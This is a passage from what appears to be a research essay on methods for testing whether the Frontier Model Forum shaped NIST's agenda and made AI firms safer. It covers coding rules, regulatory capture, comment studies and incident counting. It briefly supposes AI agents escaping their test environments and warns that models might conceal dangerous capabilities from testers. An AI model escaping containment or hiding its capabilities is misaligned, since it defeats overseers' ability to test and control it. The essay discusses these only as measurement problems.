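Any of these rules is defensible, but a researcher who used one rule for 2025 and another for 2027 could find a large shift that never happened. Shares can also mislead when the rule stays the same. If the agency publishes ten more documents on fraud and changes nothing else, the share for biological weapons falls from 10% to 8%, although the agency is doing as much work on them as before. The counts are therefore worth reporting as well.

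Coding rules can make a large difference to a study's counts. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) used the wording of each comment's title to identify which comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency came from organisations, because the public data did not show organisations' names. One rule classed 28.6% of comments as coming from organisations, and a stricter rule classed 14.4%.

The measured influence of comments also depends on whether one counts all changes or only changes of substance. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for changes of substance succeeded much less often.

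Two people should classify the documents independently, but their raw rate of agreement can be too flattering when one category is rare. If each person labels 10% of documents "catastrophic" at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

If the two people agree on 90% of documents, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. This is well short of the maximum of 1, so a researcher with that result should probably rewrite the coding rules before measuring any trend.

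### Did the coalition cause the change?

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway regulator. He predicted that the regulator would adopt "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence that the railways captured the regulator. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only that one interested observer expected this to happen.

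They ask anyone who claims capture to do three things:

- set out a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Much research stops at a correlation between policy and the industry's wishes. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) warns that such a correlation can also arise when the public and the industry want the same thing. Every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. This weakens Stigler's earlier suggestion that a regulation's purpose can be worked out from who gained by it.

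One supposedly classic case of regulatory capture does not meet this standard. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to make more frequencies available for broadcasting, and later writers attributed this to quiet pressure from existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found no evidence of such pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

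To show that a coalition influenced an agenda, researchers need evidence that it acted and that its action had an effect. They don't need to show harm or bad intent, because a coalition can change an agenda sincerely and for the better. Researchers can look for evidence of influence in several ways, each with its own limitations.

#### Preference attainment

Preference attainment measures how close an outcome is to what each party said it wanted. Suppose a coalition wants safety tests to last at most 14 days, a charity wants 90, and the final rule allows 30. The rule is 16 days from the coalition's position and 60 from the charity's. If the draft allowed 60 days, the rule moved 30 days toward the coalition's position.

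*Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns, uses a simpler version in which a researcher reads a random sample of rules and records whether each lobbying coalition got what it sought. With either version, a researcher can mistake luck for influence. The agency may have chosen 30 days because it lacked the staff for longer tests. A coalition may also have asked for 14 days because it hoped to get 30.

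#### Text reuse

Software can find passages that a rule shares with a coalition's earlier document. If a NIST standard contained three distinctive sentences from a Frontier Model Forum brief, this would be good evidence of influence, unless both had copied an older source. The method misses advice that officials paraphrase and successful advice to leave something out, which adds no text.

Similar wording can hide a large change in meaning. Changing "report within 15 days" to "report within 150 days" adds one character and makes the deadline ten times as long. When Fan and Yao checked their text-comparison software against human readers, it often failed to distinguish changes in wording alone from changes in what companies had to do.

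Another approach is to look for an idea in the final text instead of a specific passage. Judge-Lord (2022), in *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 American agencies. When commenters raised concerns about how a rule's costs and benefits would fall on different groups, the final rule was more likely to change to address them. This is close to a test of agenda-setting because it measures whether an issue entered the text, not just who won.

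#### Process tracing

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision from dated drafts, emails, calendars and interviews, then checking each rival explanation against the sequence of events. If an agency's draft listed a danger before the coalition held its workshop, the workshop was not the source. The method can also show whether a coalition only got an issue mentioned or got something done about it. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* followed one issue through several policy processes and found that agencies rarely addressed it in ways acceptable to activists.

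Interviews imperfectly fill the gap left by unrecorded conversations. Drawing on data on 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents, Susan Webb Yackee (2022) argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* that people who fail to get their way are more likely to call the process captured. This is a reason to check expert interviews, including those by Wei and colleagues, against documents.

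#### Difference-in-differences

This method compares the change in a group that a coalition reached with the change in a similar group that it didn't. Suppose biological weapons go from 10% to 25% of the documents at an agency that joins a consortium, and from 10% to 18% at an agency that stays outside. The estimated effect is:

*(25 − 10) − (18 − 10) = 7 percentage points*

The estimate is right only if the two agencies would have changed by the same amount without the consortium. It will be too high if the first agency joined because it was already becoming interested in biological weapons. Researchers faced a similar problem with companies that chose to join Responsible Care. The estimate will be too low if the outside agency also read the consortium's reports. With only two agencies, a single new director could account for all seven points.

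### What public comments reveal

American rulemaking is a good place to study influence because agencies usually publish a draft, invite comments and then publish a final rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the commenters.

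Later research found similar patterns at other stages of rulemaking and at other agencies. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that the White House reviewed before agencies could issue them. Rules were more likely to change during the review if only business groups lobbied, but not if only public interest groups did. *Comments that Count* (2026) looked at corporate governance rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Letters from publicly traded companies were more likely than others to be cited in the final rule and to lead to changes the companies favoured.

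A citation alone is poor evidence of influence, though. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports Love's argument that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly from well-resourced groups, so counting citations would probably exaggerate the influence of large companies most. This doesn't contradict Yackee and Yackee, who looked at the content of rules.

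Fan and Yao's study of the EPA is another reason for caution. They broke rules into individual obligations, such as deadlines or reporting duties. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But when obligations within the same rulemaking were compared, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Controversial rules may attract both more comments and more revisions. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

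#### Comments on AI policy

Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied in their comments on AI, but not what they achieved. They searched the Federal Register, where US agencies publish official notices, and selected 40 dockets (public files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. Each docket had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance.

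The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with near-identical campaign letters and files without usable text, which left 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of these, or 27%. If the team had kept the short comments, the business share would have been between 5% and 22%, depending on who wrote the 2,125 short comments whose authors it had not classified. Dropping short comments makes sense for a study of evidence but would distort any measure of who takes part.

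To find the evidence that commenters cited, the researchers first marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. They then had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract citations from every comment, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. On the hand-marked comments, roughly four in five of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the actual citations. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites.

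At equal comment length, businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation:

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies rely on informal sources while their associations make the legal case. A study of only the comments signed by AI companies would therefore miss some of the industry's most detailed arguments.

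These results are good evidence that companies do not overwhelm officials with published research in their comments, but they do not show that companies lack influence. A developer's unpublished test result may persuade an official without appearing as a citation, and a famous company's unsupported opinion may persuade officials more than a charity's 50 footnotes. Tran and colleagues could not test influence because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation.

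Because civil society groups cite many kinds of sources, the study also describes them as "honest brokers" who broaden officials' options. That goes too far, since a campaign group could cite many kinds of sources that all support one policy. The study did not examine how commenters used their citations.

### Issues that never appear

Studies of comments cover only what happens after an agency has decided what to propose. In *Inside the Black Box*, West (2009) argues that officials often make the most important decisions before the comment period, because they need a specific proposal for people to comment on. *Ex Parte*, a study of lobbying at this earlier stage, distinguishes agenda building, in which groups get their subjects into a proposal, from agenda blocking, in which they keep subjects out.

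A powerful coalition can look weak if it blocks issues before they reach the public record. Suppose a coalition and its critics disagree on ten issues. The coalition gets six dropped before the agency publishes its draft, then loses on three of the remaining four. A researcher who reads the public record will conclude that the coalition won on 25% of the issues, but it got its way on 70%.

The best remedy is to list risks from independent sources, such as court cases and incident records, before looking at the agenda. If the agenda omits one, the researcher can look for evidence that someone proposed it, such as a rejected workshop session or a paragraph that was cut between drafts. It also helps to check whether similar agencies with no links to the coalition took up the risk.

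A danger may be absent from an agency's agenda for reasons other than a coalition's influence. The agency may lack legal authority over it or think another department is handling it. Even a careful list of dangers will miss those that nobody outside the companies knows about.

### Do coalition members keep their promises?

Scoring AI companies against their voluntary safety commitments could also reveal whether a coalition's members behave differently from other companies. In 2023 AI companies began signing eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using what each company had published by the end of 2024.

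Company scores averaged 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% in that category, and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that membership made companies more responsible, because all six were among the seven companies that signed the commitments in the first round. The data can't separate the effect of membership from whatever led those companies to sign early.

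At least two of the 30 questions were about having a forum or mechanism for sharing information, so joining the Forum may have raised members' scores directly. But two questions account for only about seven points of the roughly 34-point gap between the groups. The scores also depend on disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score zero for security.

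At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. The team came from SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped develop the risk management model behind the criteria, so the scores partly measure how closely the frameworks match SaferAI's own ideal.

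Most of the companies scored close to zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on established categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. A shared industry agenda could have narrowed their attention, but these may also just be the dangers developers understand best.

A ranking of published frameworks also leaves out companies that never published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that promised to publish a framework had failed to do so, including all three Chinese companies.

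### Did safety improve?

A company can keep every promise and still have a catastrophe, or break them all and be lucky. A clean record settles very little. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in each company-year (one company operating for one year), the chance of none in *n* company-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would leave a 5% chance of such a record:

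*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Five companies that operate for ten years without a catastrophe provide 50 company-years of evidence, which is consistent with an annual risk of up to 6% per company. Ruling out an annual risk above 0.1% would require 3,000 company-years, or 600 years for the same five companies.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that companies fail independently and that the risk stays constant. If all five use similar models with the same hidden flaw, their 50 company-years may provide little more evidence than ten. New models also keep changing the risk. Stelling and colleagues add that an irreversible disaster could leave no chance to learn from it the way other industries have learned from their accidents.

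A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a coalition worked. Suppose the coalition either halved each company's annual risk of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% or had no effect. The chance that five companies go ten years without a catastrophe is about 78% if it worked and 61% if it didn't. After ten such years, someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be only about 56% confident that the coalition helped.

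#### Counting precursors

Precursors provide more data. If they are the main route to a catastrophe, then:

*yearly risk ≈ precursors per year × chance that each becomes a catastrophe*

Suppose AI agents escape from their test environments 200 times a year, and each escape has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is about 2% a year. If a coalition's safety work cuts the number of escapes to 100 and nothing else changes, the risk falls to about 1%. That drop in escapes is large enough to detect within a year.

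But newer models may well be more capable, which could make each escape more dangerous. If each escape is three times as dangerous, the risk rises from 2% to 3% even though the number of escapes falls from 200 to 100 a year.

Better reporting can make progress look like failure. If companies report 20% of 500 escapes one year and 60% of 250 the next, the number of reports rises from 100 to 150 although the number of escapes has halved. Reports can also fall without any drop in escapes if a coalition publishes league tables and its members start to define "escape" more narrowly. The count may also track the wrong problem, as BP's injury figures did before the Texas City refinery explosion.

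Outside testers can avoid some of these problems by running the same trials on every new model and reporting failures per 1,000 attempts. The results then don't depend on a company's willingness to report its own incidents. Some of the trials would have to stay secret, as Hassabis has suggested, so that developers can't train for them. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced models might conceal dangerous capabilities, so testers should also compare their results with a random sample of records from real use.

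### A protocol for the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a good candidate for a full assessment because it publishes clear priorities and has sent several formal comments to NIST, the parent agency of CAISI. A researcher could ask whether the Forum led NIST to pay more attention to biological misuse, whether it kept loss of control off NIST's agenda, and whether its members became safer.

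1. **Fix the rules in advance.** List about 20 risks from sources outside the industry, including both routine harms and possible catastrophes, and write the coding rules before reading NIST's documents.
2. **Measure the agenda.** Collect NIST's documents, tests and job advertisements on AI from 2021 onwards, so that the record begins well before the Forum's launch in July 2023. Have two people code them without knowing what the Forum recommended, and report the results under at least two reasonable coding rules.
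3. **Compare topics.** For each subject on which the Forum published a brief, compare NIST's attention before and after publication with its attention to subjects the Forum ignored.
4. **Trace specific advice.** Take each recommendation in the Forum's comments, check whether anyone else had made it earlier, and look for it in successive NIST drafts. Do the same for recommendations from civil society groups.
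5. **Test the models.** Have outsiders run the same trials on models from members and non-members at every major release.

The third step is more practical than comparing NIST with foreign agencies, since the Forum's members talk to them too. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of public comments to 44 US federal agencies, could help show whether the same concerns were rising elsewhere in government.

| Hypothesis | Data needed | What would count against it |
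|---|---|---|
| NIST gave more attention to biological misuse | Documents, tests and, if available, staff hours since 2021 | No rise, or a rise that disappears under another reasonable coding rule |
| The Forum caused the rise | Dated drafts, meeting records, and the Forum's briefs and comments | Attention rose before the Forum published, or rose as much for subjects it ignored |
| The Forum kept loss of control off the agenda | The outside list of risks, rejected proposals, minutes and interviews | Nobody proposed more work on it, or agencies without links to the Forum neglected it just as much |
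| Membership made companies safer | Identical outside tests, and serious incidents per hour of use | Non-members improved as fast, or members were as far ahead before they joined |

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after its founders, so a researcher could compare each company's practices before and after joining. With only two late joiners, the comparison would be suggestive at best.

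Much of the data for testing the first hypothesis is already public. Testing the second requires records of meetings, and researchers might get some of these through the Freedom of Information Act, which Tran and colleagues used to request 146 comments that an agency had not published. Officials can still withhold some internal discussions and companies' trade secrets. The act doesn't apply to private bodies such as the Forum, so the third hypothesis will be hard to test unless the Forum releases its minutes or someone who attended its meetings is willing to talk.
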